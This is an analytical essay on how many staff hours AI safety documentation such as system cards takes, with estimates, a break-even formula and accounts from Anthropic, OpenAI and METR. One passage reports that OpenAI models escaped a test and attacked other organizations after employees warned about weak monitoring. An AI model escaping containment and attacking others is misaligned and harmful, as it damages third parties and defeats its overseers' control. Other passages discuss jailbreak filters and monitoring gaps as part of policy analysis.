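A regulator can make companies careful without reading every report closely. If it examined one report in five and noticed a serious false claim half the time (both numbers are invented), it would catch only 10% of such claims. But a company that doesn't know which report will be checked has to weigh that risk each time, and the possible fine in the EU is large. The threat is much weaker in California. A developer can limit what Cal OES learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly, as LawAI points out, and the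 agency has no power under SB 53 to ask for more.

Companies will notice whether regulators read their reports, and a developer that files four summaries without getting a question will probably put less effort into the fifth. Regulators could reassure the public, without revealing any secrets, by publishing how many filings they received, how many led to questions, and how many a company had to correct. The Commission has already confirmed to Euractiv that one report was never filed.

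## How many staff hours does documentation take?

Estimates of the time documentation takes range from 40 minutes for a short model card to 2,810 hours for a company's first year under one state law. Only the 40-minute estimate comes from someone who did the work. The rest are forecasts, and several cover audits, staff training or new safety tests as well as documents. A reasonable guess for a frontier system card is a few hundred hours of writing and checking, on top of several thousand hours of testing, but neither number comes from a developer's own records.

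### Forty minutes for a short card

In the download experiment by Liang and colleagues, one employee wrote 42 model cards in an average of 40 minutes each, or 28 hours in total. The models were already on the site, and the researchers mention no new tests.

At the same pace, a system card of average length, about 30,700 words, would take 34 hours to write. No developer could produce one in a week, because almost every paragraph reports a result that someone has to look up, check and agree to publish. The calculation suggests that typing is a small part of the job.

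A Hugging Face user study, cited by Liang and colleagues, found that the sections on a model's limitations and uses were the hardest to write. A system card has far more of this material than a 600-word model card, so each page probably takes more staff time to write.

### An official estimate that nobody could check

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, proposed a quarterly survey of companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations or own very large computing clusters. BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined (Federal Register, 2024). It expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, and the figure people usually quote, 333 hours per company, is 5,000 divided by 15. With five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each. The notice does not explain how BIS arrived at 5,000.

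Each quarter, a company would have emailed BIS about any training it was doing or planned to do in the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions about the security of the training process, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one. At 333 hours a year, each round would take about 83 hours, or two weeks of one person's time. That seems plausible if the company is copying out results it already has, but low if several departments must approve the answers.

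Three trade groups told BIS that the estimate was too low. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) used the words "vastly underestimates". SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, cited its members' experience, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had surveyed its members. None offered a better estimate. This weakens their case, because BIS had already sent companies a mandatory survey on these subjects in January 2024, and any member that filled it in could have said how long it took. All three also wanted BIS to ask for reports less often, so they had a reason to describe the work as heavy.

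The Chamber's list of who would have to contribute is more useful than its verdict. The Chamber named the teams that run the computing infrastructure, build the models, evaluate and red-team them, and forecast customers' computing needs, plus the lawyers who support those teams. If ten of these people met for an hour four times a quarter to coordinate (an invented schedule), the meetings alone would take 160 staff hours a year, almost half the official figure.

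Nobody found out who was right, because the proposed rule appears never to have taken effect. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025), and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule only as a proposal.

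### Asking chatbots to play compliance officer

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) tried to improve on the official number by asking three language models. Rinehart told each one to act as a compliance officer at a company subject to the BIS rule and to estimate the hours needed in the first year. The estimates were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude.

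For this rule, one model's estimate is below the official 333 hours and another's is only 14% above it, which doesn't fit Rinehart's conclusion that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than official sources. The fourfold spread between models that read the same rule is another reason to doubt the estimates, since none of the models had records of how long such work takes. Rinehart concedes that the estimates are "heroic" and offers them as a gut check, and they can't support much more than that.

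The case for distrusting official estimates is stronger. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, the federal government's auditor, examined 200 estimates of paperwork burden. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. The 333-hour estimate could easily be wrong too, but with errors in both directions, the review gives no particular reason to think it is too low.

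Rinehart also quotes Peko Wan, the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, who thought the BIS rule could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At $300 an hour, that would be roughly 1,900 to 2,700 hours a year. Rinehart doesn't explain how Wan arrived at this estimate.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) applied a similar method to the RAISE Act. The models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. These are the only hour estimates in this section for a law that now requires frontier developers to publish reports, but they are based on the June 2025 version of the bill, before the March 2026 amendments.

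A Claude conversation posted online as *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis* is probably one of the chats behind these ranges, because its highest annual figure is also 1,600 hours. It adds up its own figures incorrectly, giving a first-year total of 2,100 to 2,800 hours when the eight items it lists add up to 1,900 to 2,600. For later years it gives 1,200 to 1,600 hours, but the items add up to 800 to 1,115. If this conversation is the source, the top of Rinehart's annual range is nearly 500 hours too high according to the chatbot's own estimates for each item.

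Most of those hours would not go into documents about a model. In the first year, record-keeping and publication take 350 to 500 hours, and developing the safety protocol takes another 400 to 600. The rest goes to work such as outside audits, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and contract review.

### What Europe's rules might cost

The most useful estimate for Europe separates testing from paperwork. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put a price on the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, known as Article 28b. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it estimated:

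- **Internal evaluations:** €362,500, for two researchers and three legal or operations staff working full time for three months.
- **External evaluations:** €101,162, based on expert interviews and the price of similar checks in other regulated industries.
- **Technical documentation and quality management:** €360,000.

About €330,000 of the last item pays for a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to make sure it follows the rules. The technical documentation itself costs only €20,000 to €30,000, or roughly 200 to 300 hours of work at the €200,000 salary The Future Society assumed for legal and operations staff.

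The evaluation team's three months come to about 2,600 hours. The Future Society assumed that evaluations take a third longer for each tenfold increase in training compute, so evaluating a model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 4,600 hours. By its method, internal testing takes at least about 15 times as long as the document.

The documentation figure is the weakest part of The Future Society's estimate. The group took it from the European Commission's 2021 estimate for "high-risk" AI systems, which are finished products for sensitive uses, and assumed that the cost would not grow with the size of the model. Neither the Commission's estimate nor the Parliament's draft covered the detailed justifications that companies now write in Model Reports. The Future Society also wanted stricter rules and was arguing they would be cheap, though it did use San Francisco salaries and counted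 only work beyond what companies were already doing.

The Code of Practice that introduced Model Reports does not estimate the time or resources they require. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the Code says only that work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden", which means less work than proving compliance another way but could still mean a lot of work.

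### What California's law adds

The BIS estimate of 83 hours a quarter is probably the nearest comparison for SB 53. Both sets of requirements use a threshold of 10^26 operations and, by default, a quarterly schedule. The estimate may be too high for California, because SB 53 requires only a summary of assessments of risk from internal use, while BIS also wanted details of computing clusters and security.

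The staff hours needed for SB 53's release documents are harder to estimate because the developer decides how much to write. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July 2025 draft, noted that the bill set no particular standards for a company's plans. A company that does little testing could describe it in an afternoon. The draft also let developers reuse an earlier answer if the reasoning behind it had not materially changed, so a second report should take less time than the first.

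Total staff hours also depend on the number of releases. Anthropic released Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 between June and November 2026. If each took 600 hours to document, which is a made-up figure, the total would be 3,000 hours in five months, or three to four people working full time.

### Why the totals are so far apart

The estimates cover different work, and the largest ones mostly include more than documentation.

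| What the estimate covers | Staff hours | Where the number came from | Includes testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short model card (Liang and colleagues) | 0.7 | Reported average for 42 cards | No |
| BIS survey, per company per year | 333 with 15 companies; 1,000 with five | Official estimate with no published method | Apparently not |
| BIS survey, first year (Rinehart) | 280 to 1,140 | Three chatbots | Unclear |
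| Technical documentation under the draft EU rules (The Future Society) | About 200 to 300, converted from euros | Commission estimate for a different kind of product | No |
| Internal evaluations under the draft EU rules (The Future Society) | About 2,600 to 4,600 per model | Assumed team size and duration | Yes |
| RAISE Act as of June 2025, first year (Rinehart) | 1,070 to 2,810 | Chatbots | Probably some, along with audits and legal work |

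Only tests that a company runs because of a document belong in that document's total, and none of these estimates separates them out.

The work behind a system card has four parts, and dropping the card would save a different share of each.

**Testing** includes running benchmarks, attacking the model and helping outside evaluators. Staff would probably do most of this work even if the company didn't publish a model card, because the company needs the results to decide whether to release the model.

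**Analysis** requires staff to read transcripts, work out why a score changed, and decide whether the model has reached a dangerous threshold. The researchers who designed the tests are the hardest to replace for this work. The release decision also requires some of it, but managers can act on a rough chart and a conversation, while a published claim has to hold up against hostile readers' criticism.

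A technical writer can do much of the **drafting**, but only after getting the facts from the researchers, who then have to check the text.

Legal and security clearance comes last, when the least time is left. Lawyers look for statements that the company can't support. Security staff and biologists look for details that would help an attacker. If reviewers cut a paragraph, its author may have to rewrite any conclusion that depended on it.

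A company might divide the work after testing like this. All the numbers are invented:

| Stage | Total hours | Hours from safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis for the card | 250 | 150 |
| Drafting | 200 | 60 |
| Legal and security clearance | 150 | 15 |
| Total | 600 | 225 |

Total hours alone don't show which new hire would help safety researchers, who do 37.5% of the work in this example. Another lawyer would save them almost no time, but an analyst who understood the tests might save them a good part of their 150 hours.

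### What staffing disclosures can't tell you

It isn't clear whether any frontier developer has published how many staff hours a system card took. Other company disclosures are a poor substitute. A contributor list shows who worked on a project, but it can list someone who spent a month on it alongside someone who reviewed two pages, without distinguishing them. A job advertisement for a compliance writer shows that the company wants to hire one, but not how much of that work researchers do in the meantime.

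The Future Society's estimate shows that working out a cost from this kind of evidence takes a lot of guessing. It took its top salary, €424,906, from an Anthropic advertisement for a research scientist to test models' hacking abilities, which is reasonable evidence of what an hour of such a person's time costs. For the cost of building GPT-4, it started with OpenAI's reported staff spending in 2022, $89.31 million, and simply assumed that half the staff worked on the model. An outsider estimating the cost of a system card from a company's payroll would have to make a much bolder assumption, because a system card takes a much smaller share of staff time.

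Financial filings have the same limitation. Investors look for such numbers in documents like Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. But companies normally report spending under broad headings such as research and development, which would include both a safety researcher's experiments and the week the same person spent checking a system card.

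A time sheet from one release would be better evidence than all of these. It would need to separate the four kinds of work and record whether each hour came from a safety researcher. The company would also have to judge which tests it would have run anyway, which insiders can do far better than outsiders.

### When would a card pay for itself?

Even without good figures for hours, we can work out how much a card would have to achieve to justify the time spent on it. The following example uses illustrative numbers, none of them from a real company.

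Suppose a card takes 600 staff hours beyond the testing, at $300 an hour, for a total of $180,000. Suppose also that 3,000 companies that deploy the model read the card, and that 1% of them change a decision because of it. Those 30 decisions must be worth an average of $6,000 each for the card to break even.

An hour of a safety researcher's time may be worth more to the company's safety work than the researcher is paid, because few people can do the job. If it is worth five times as much and safety researchers do all 600 hours, the cost rises to $900,000, and each changed decision must be worth $30,000 to break even. If they do 37.5% of the work, as in the table above, the cost is $450,000 and the break-even value is $15,000.

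The general formula is:

V = H × w × (1 − s + s × m) ÷ (N × p)

- V is the value that each changed decision must have, on average.
- H is the number of staff hours that the company would save by not producing the card.
- w is the cost of an hour.
- s is the share of the hours that safety researchers work.
- m is the value of a safety researcher's hour, as a multiple of what it costs.
- N is the number of deployers who read the card.
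- p is the share of them who change a decision because of it.

The formula should count only decisions that the card improves, because a hospital that misreads a chart in the card and rejects a suitable model has also changed its decision. The formula also leaves out the card's value to researchers, regulators and the developer's own staff, so it compares all the hours spent on the card with the benefit to deployers alone.

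The dispute about testing affects H. If the company ran 2,600 hours of evaluations only because of the card, H would be 3,200 and each decision would have to be worth $32,000, even with researchers' time at its ordinary cost. Including those evaluations raises the required value slightly more than valuing every hour at five times its cost would.

The answer changes even more with p, the share of readers who change a decision:

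| Readers who change a decision | Changed decisions | Break-even value at ordinary cost | Break-even value if every hour is worth five times its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | $600 | $3,000 |
| 1% | 30 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 0.1% | 3 | $60,000 | $300,000 |

Doubling the hours has the same effect on V as halving the number of readers, so the unknown with the widest plausible range matters most. The cost of an hour is fairly well known. A Californian impact assessment that Rinehart discusses used $56.40 for a mix of clerks, compliance officers and lawyers, about a fifth of the $300 in this example. A range of 300 to 3,000 would cover most plausible values for the number of hours. No study has measured the share of readers who act on a system card, so it could be one in ten or one in 10,000. A rough survey of deployers would therefore narrow the estimate of V more than an exact record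 of staff time would.

The average can also obscure the few decisions that matter. Cancelling one order like Bank B's would save $2 million, more than twice the card's cost even at $900,000. But before anyone reads the card, its expected value to Bank B is only $100,000, so it would take nine such banks to cover that cost.

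## Does documentation draw safety researchers away from technical work?

Documentation takes some safety researchers away from technical work, mainly in the weeks before a release, but there is little evidence that it displaces much research overall. Holden Karnofsky at Anthropic made the clearest insider complaint, but he mostly objected to safeguards that the company could not realistically build, and he found working on one of its safety reports useful. OpenAI staff who have resigned or talked to reporters mostly blame release dates and a shortage of computing power.

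### One remark in a long post

Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work on its policy and led the rewrite that the company released in February 2026. He explained the changes in a long personal post the same day.

In his post, Karnofsky warned that a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) can do harm if it demands safeguards that take a huge amount of work for a modest gain in safety. He added in parentheses that safety-minded employees often do much of the work an RSP creates, and they "risk being diverted from what should be their top priorities to RSP compliance".

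Karnofsky was well placed to see who did the work, but didn't say how many hours it took or name any project that was abandoned. Commenters pointed out that Karnofsky has a financial interest in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about an argument for looser commitments. But the observation about who does the work doesn't obviously serve that interest, and I see no particular reason to doubt it.

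The examples in the post are nearly all about safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, partly to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. To resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), staff had to build filters into Anthropic's products, deal with customers whose legitimate requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partner companies to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have done all this without something like the policy, but is unsure whether the results were worth the effort.

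The planned higher levels were a bigger problem. Anthropic's leaders thought its models could plausibly need them within two years, and staff generally understood that the company would then have to stop state-backed hackers from stealing its models. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

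The old policy also put Anthropic under enormous pressure to conclude in its risk assessments that a model fell short of the higher thresholds, because the company would have had to pause or slow down if it concluded that the model had crossed one. Karnofsky had felt this pressure, but didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements. Shorter documents would not have helped, because the pressure came from what the company would have to do if a model crossed a threshold.

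Anthropic's policy did change what some technical researchers worked on. They developed Constitutional Classifiers, a defence against jailbreaks, largely because the policy created a need for it, and Karnofsky conceded that this was not obviously better than what they would have done otherwise. If the other work would have been more valuable, the policy caused a real loss. But the researchers moved from one technical safety project to another, and would have done so even if Anthropic had published nothing about it.

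### A useful report to write

When Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections, it wanted a written explanation, for its board and the public, of why it believed it met its own standard. Karnofsky worked on that document, the ASL-3 safeguards report, and found the work helpful. The team had to collect information from many parts of the company, which gave them a much better idea of where the protections were weakest and which parts of the safety argument mattered most.

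The report continued to affect decisions after Anthropic published it. When staff considered changing the filters or exempting a customer, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the decision in the next update. They could still go ahead, but they needed a reason they were willing to write down.

An internal memo would probably have exposed the weak points just as well. The later restraint depends more on outside readers, because staff don't have to justify a change to people who never see it. Karnofsky may have been inclined to think well of a report that took a lot of work, but was willing to criticize other parts of the policy.

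In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause and expanded its public risk assessments. Karnofsky is the best-known firsthand source on the diversion of safety staff, yet he was enthusiastic about the expanded assessments. He expected them to be easier to write honestly, because the writers only have to describe the risk and don't have to show that the company met a standard. However, a finding of high risk now commits Anthropic to much less.

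### What happens when a document can delay a release

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, raised a different problem in August 2025: when a document is due can matter as much as how long it is. The argument goes like this:

1. Companies already test a model and publish a card when they release it, so it is convenient to attach new disclosure requirements to the release.
2. Companies are often in a massive rush to release models, and a release is already complicated.
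3. If an unfinished document can delay a release, managers will push staff to finish it on time, even if the quality suffers.
4. Safety researchers will do some of that work, and will use their time inefficiently because they have to do it in a hurry.
5. The deadline buys little safety in return, because most of the risk probably comes from models in use inside the company, and staff have very likely been using the model before its release.

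Safety researchers at the hypothetical company in the previous section spend 225 hours on each card after testing. Spread over three months, that is less than half of one person's working time, but in the two weeks before a release it takes nearly three people working full time. The same people also have to deal with any strange test result that appears in those weeks.

Anthropic's corrections to the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggest it may have been written in a rush, but a 319-page document would probably contain a few mistakes even with more time.

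The point about internal use has better support. OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. If a company decides a model is too dangerous to sell but continues to use it, a reporting duty that starts at release will never apply. A commenter on Greenblatt's post added that risk assessments tied to release might discourage companies from releasing their best models, so more progress would happen in secret.

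Greenblatt would prefer quarterly reports, or a deadline some weeks after each release, such as a month. Companies might also have to report on an unreleased model if it is clearly more capable than their public ones and they have used it internally for longer than a set period. They could wait a few months before publishing, which would give them time to decide what to disclose and make them less likely to reveal a coming product.

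The main drawback of quarterly reports is that people may use a model before they can read about its risks. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. If it had first described the model's risks in a quarterly report at the end of September, customers would have used the model for about 16 weeks without that information. Critics, who got a hidden safeguard changed within two days, might also not have learned about it until the autumn.

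Greenblatt accepts that a report may come too late for a particular model. In effect, the company would treat test results from an earlier model as evidence about the next one. This works if models improve gradually and the company's safeguards are strong enough for any model it might reasonably train in the next several months, ideally six.

That margin runs out sooner when research speeds up, as Greenblatt noted. If model capabilities improved 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's estimate of the speed-up in Anthropic's research, a six-month margin would last just over three months. A quarterly report would then arrive about when the margin ran out.

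Greenblatt also considered requiring companies to report before they use a model internally. This would cover the risk earlier, but it would worsen the rush, and companies would resist describing unannounced products. The start of internal use would also be hard to define, because companies train and use models in increasingly complicated ways.

Current rules tie only some reporting to model releases. California requires a report at release and, by default, quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, while the EU Code sometimes lets a company deliver its Model Report up to three weeks late. Greenblatt had predicted that new duties would mostly be tied to releases, and allowed that this might be the right choice if nothing else proved workable.

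### What people at other companies complain about

David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years at the company. He was well placed to notice if paperwork was the main thing keeping OpenAI's safety staff from their work. But his complaint in The Atlantic, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), was that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care, and he blamed the company's culture. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety practices.

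Robinson's account fits Greenblatt's argument better than it fits a general complaint about documents. A safety report due on launch day competes for staff time with everything else due that day, and Robinson wanted more time for care. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Robinson wanted AI labs to run like nuclear plants, which would presumably mean more documentation and more time to do it properly.

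Faster releases have also hurt testing. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 but gave testers only days for o3, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

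The lengths of the cards suggest that writing about the tests didn't take time away from running them. GPT-4's card had 60 pages and the card for o3 and o4-mini had 33, so the document shrank along with the testing period. A tight release schedule would explain both changes, but two cards are too few to settle the question, and page counts are a crude measure of effort.

In a more recent case of the same pressure, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked other organizations. The employees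 had found the time to identify the problem but lacked a manager who would act on it.

Safety researchers can also run short of computing power. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, resigned in 2024 and wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute", Lawfare reported. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but the team got only about 1% to 2%, according to a New Yorker investigation summarized by Tech Brew. Researchers who spend less time on system cards can't do much with the extra time if they lack the computing power to run their experiments.

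The evidence from Google DeepMind is second-hand. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a study of the labs' published research, reports that safety researchers at DeepMind told its author it was harder for them to get resources or permission to publish. The study also found a clear fall in the safety share of Anthropic's research output. It suggests the share fell because the company's product teams had started publishing more, in which case the amount of safety work could have stayed the same. The fall may therefore not be due to Anthropic's very long cards.

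Meta's staff seem to have said little in public about whether documentation interferes with their research. Meta disclosed much less about its safeguards than Anthropic or OpenAI in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, so its staff may have had less documentation to write.

All this testimony is biased toward serious grievances, because those are what people tend to resign or call a reporter over. Someone who spent three weeks checking tables would probably just complain to a colleague. The lack of public complaints about paperwork is therefore only weak evidence that it takes little time.

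### How much research time is at stake?

By one press count, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at four leading labs worked full-time on safety, including about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. These totals depend heavily on which jobs count as safety work, but they allow a rough calculation.

Suppose OpenAI's 200 people each work 1,800 hours a year, or 360,000 hours in total. If OpenAI published ten cards a year and each took 225 hours of researchers' time (an invented figure), the cards would take 2,250 hours, or 0.6% of the total. If each card took ten times as long, the share would be about 6%.

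The burden looks much heavier if only a few people can do the work. Suppose the five specialists who designed the most important tests do all 225 hours of work themselves. Each would spend 45 hours on every card, which is more than half of their working time in the two weeks before a release. With ten releases a year, each would spend 450 hours, or a quarter of their working year. Small teams would also be stretched. At a company with three safety staff, four such cards a year would take a sixth of their combined time.

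A lab can accurately report that documentation takes under 1% of its safety team's time even if its best expert on testing AI models for biological weapons risks loses a quarter of the year to it. The expert's lost time may matter more for research than the team-wide figure, because few other people can do that job.

### Would the same people otherwise do research?

Some of the people who work on documentation would otherwise be doing technical safety work. In one job listing, OpenAI wanted someone to combine longer-term safety research with hands-on launch work and contribute to system cards and safety reports. In a job like that, time spent on a system card probably comes out of research, unless launch work would have taken up that time instead.

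Other people who work on the documents would not be doing research anyway. OpenAI advertises a salary of $220,000 to $245,000 for a *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems* to take charge of writing system cards from start to finish. The company lists the job under marketing, and candidates need to be exceptional writers who can learn technical subjects quickly. Its *Program Manager, Safety* would streamline safety reviews and gather contributions from research, product, legal and policy staff.

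An editor can't take over everything, because the advertised job involves working closely with researchers, evaluators and red-teamers. In the invented company, researchers spend only 60 of their 225 hours on drafting. Even if an editor did all the drafting without asking them any questions, the researchers would still spend 165 hours on analysis and clearance.

The hours that documentation takes away from research are hard to count. Karnofsky's main task at Anthropic, for example, was the policy, so time spent on the safeguards report was part of the job. Counting every hour a safety-minded person spends on a document as lost research would exaggerate the loss.

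### Would the tests go ahead anyway?

Documentation does mostly draw safety researchers away from technical work. OpenAI describes outside evaluations as a supplement to those it conducts under its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it tested a model for dangerous capabilities once its training compute reached four times that of the last model tested, and retested its most capable model every three months. It adapted its public report on tests of Claude 3 Opus from one it had already given its board.

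In that case, the tests and a write-up existed before the public version. Publishing still took some work, though much less than the testing program. In the discussion of the 2024 post, an Anthropic employee remarked that sharing internal documents takes a lot of review time and that a reader may seize on a misinterpretation.

Critics of documentation could reply that companies run some of these tests only because they have publicly promised to. After Anthropic switched on ASL-3, it spent more than nine months trying to determine how dangerous its models were in the relevant area, including with a well-funded randomized trial. By February 2026 it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, but could not make a good enough case that it was low. If the company ran the trial mainly to find out whether a model had crossed a line in its policy, the policy was expensive. But it would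 have needed the trial to decide that even if it had never published a report.

### Do public promises bring in more staff?

A public promise can help a safety team get more people, while the argument that documentation displaces technical work usually rests on the assumption that the team's size is fixed. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that its policy had given structure to internal discussions about headcount. About 8% of its employees then worked on security or related areas, and it expected that share to grow. Karnofsky credits the policy with making the company expand its security staff more aggressively. OpenAI says in its job advertisement for an editor that it is expanding its safety transparency work.

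The extra staff may not have the skills to help the busiest researchers. A new security engineer, for example, can't judge whether a model's refusal in a test was genuine. The policy also doesn't fully explain the security hiring, because Anthropic had commercial reasons to protect models that were becoming more valuable to thieves.

When a company or an evaluation group hires experienced safety researchers to run its tests, it can also shift the shortage to the teams they leave. Commenters on Karnofsky's post argued at length about whether this had happened.

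One critic estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had shifted toward a plan in which groups like METR would test models and companies would commit to acting on the results. A commenter thought this overstated the shift, because groups such as Redwood Research had continued to work on reducing misalignment. The commenter also thought that METR and Apollo, another evaluation group, had moved away from that plan at least a year earlier.

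A METR employee who tracks this issue in hiring answered that only two or three of the current staff had worked full time on technical AI safety before they joined. Another commenter listed 14 people at METR who had long been part of the AI safety community and would probably have worked on a related project if they hadn't joined. The employee went through most of the names and said that several had come from policy work or grantmaking, one had joined straight from an undergraduate degree, and another had been partway through a doctorate.

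The METR employee counted the jobs that people had left, while the critic cared about the jobs they would have taken instead. The critic's question is the right one for measuring displacement, although it is much harder to answer. A graduate who chooses METR over an alignment team has not left a technical safety job, but the alignment team still has one fewer researcher than it would have had.

The argument was about careers in evaluation, and a person who spends five years designing tests might spend only a few weeks of that time on system cards. Even if the 60% estimate is correct, it is very weak evidence of how much research the cards displace.

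### Is writing up results part of research?

Researchers normally write up their work, and they often discover problems while doing so. For example, an author who has to explain why a score went up may find that the new model had access to a tool that the old one lacked. In the invented company, researchers spend 225 hours on the card, 150 of them on analysis. If they would have wanted to do half of that analysis (75 hours) anyway, the card displaces at most 150 hours of other work.

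A required model card might even help some researchers publish. If DeepMind's safety staff do have trouble getting permission to publish, they could make a result public through a card the company must release, as long as the result fits in it and the company's lawyers don't remove it.

But researchers choose the question for a paper, while system cards mostly report the same tests on each new model. An author probably learns a lot from the first card and much less from the fifth, when many of the results have barely changed. Karnofsky was praising a report that Anthropic had never had to write before, so it would also be useful to hear from people who have written many system cards.

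## Could the same information be produced with less staff time?

Much of a company's new system card repeats the previous one, so the most obvious way to save time is to write the shared parts once. Other proposals are to shorten the document, standardize it or have a language model draft it. Each of these could save some writing time, but not much of the time safety researchers spend working out what the results mean.

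### One report for several models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of how many models the company releases. The rule dates from version 3.0 in February and remains in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8.

Each report covers every model that was publicly available on a chosen date, no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers models that only staff use if Anthropic judges that they pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report, either from misalignment or from automating research. Any internal model that does large-scale research entirely on its own is covered automatically.

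The writers have to describe the main threats, the safeguards and the evidence about each model, then estimate the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. They must also review decisions to start using new models internally and any safety goals the company missed.

If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. This can be an update that explains how the new model changes the earlier conclusions. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 similarly referred readers to the August report. But the card was still very long, so the Risk Report has not replaced the system card.

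The time saved depends on how many releases each report covers. Suppose a Risk Report takes 600 hours to write and lets staff cut 150 hours from each system card (both figures are invented). The company breaks even at four releases per report. With five releases, it saves 150 hours if one report covers them all, but spends an extra 450 hours if it writes two.

A report takes less staff time when it groups similar models. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report focused on Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, and covered the company's other models in about a page.

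A fixed schedule also avoids some of the pre-release rush that Greenblatt warned about. Anthropic introduced the 30-day gap in July partly so that writers would not have to add very recent developments at short notice. However, readers get older information and may need to read two documents to understand one model.

The same text could also serve regulators. In their GovAI post *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund noted that Risk Reports seem to contain broadly what is expected in California's quarterly summaries and the EU Code's Model Reports. Anthropic currently uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy. Regulators could save it some work by accepting extracts from the Risk Report, although a company that publishes every six months would still have to send California a summary between reports.

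### What outside reviewers can see

Anthropic can redact the public version of a Risk Report to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or personal privacy. It must disclose every redaction and tries to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees get the full text and can object if the public version leaves out something important.

The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader could not judge Anthropic's conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review.

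Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report with almost no redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether its redactions were reasonable.

Williams and Freund's first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause. They came to think the Risk Reports added significant value, especially on internal models, and wrote that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also doubted that Anthropic admitting to unacceptable risk in a report would alarm people as much as a pause.

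Anthropic has since arranged more outside review than its policy requires. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

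METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), including to extensive private data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the Risk Report would have had a hard time reaching that second conclusion. But readers didn't get it until November 5, about 16 weeks after July 15.

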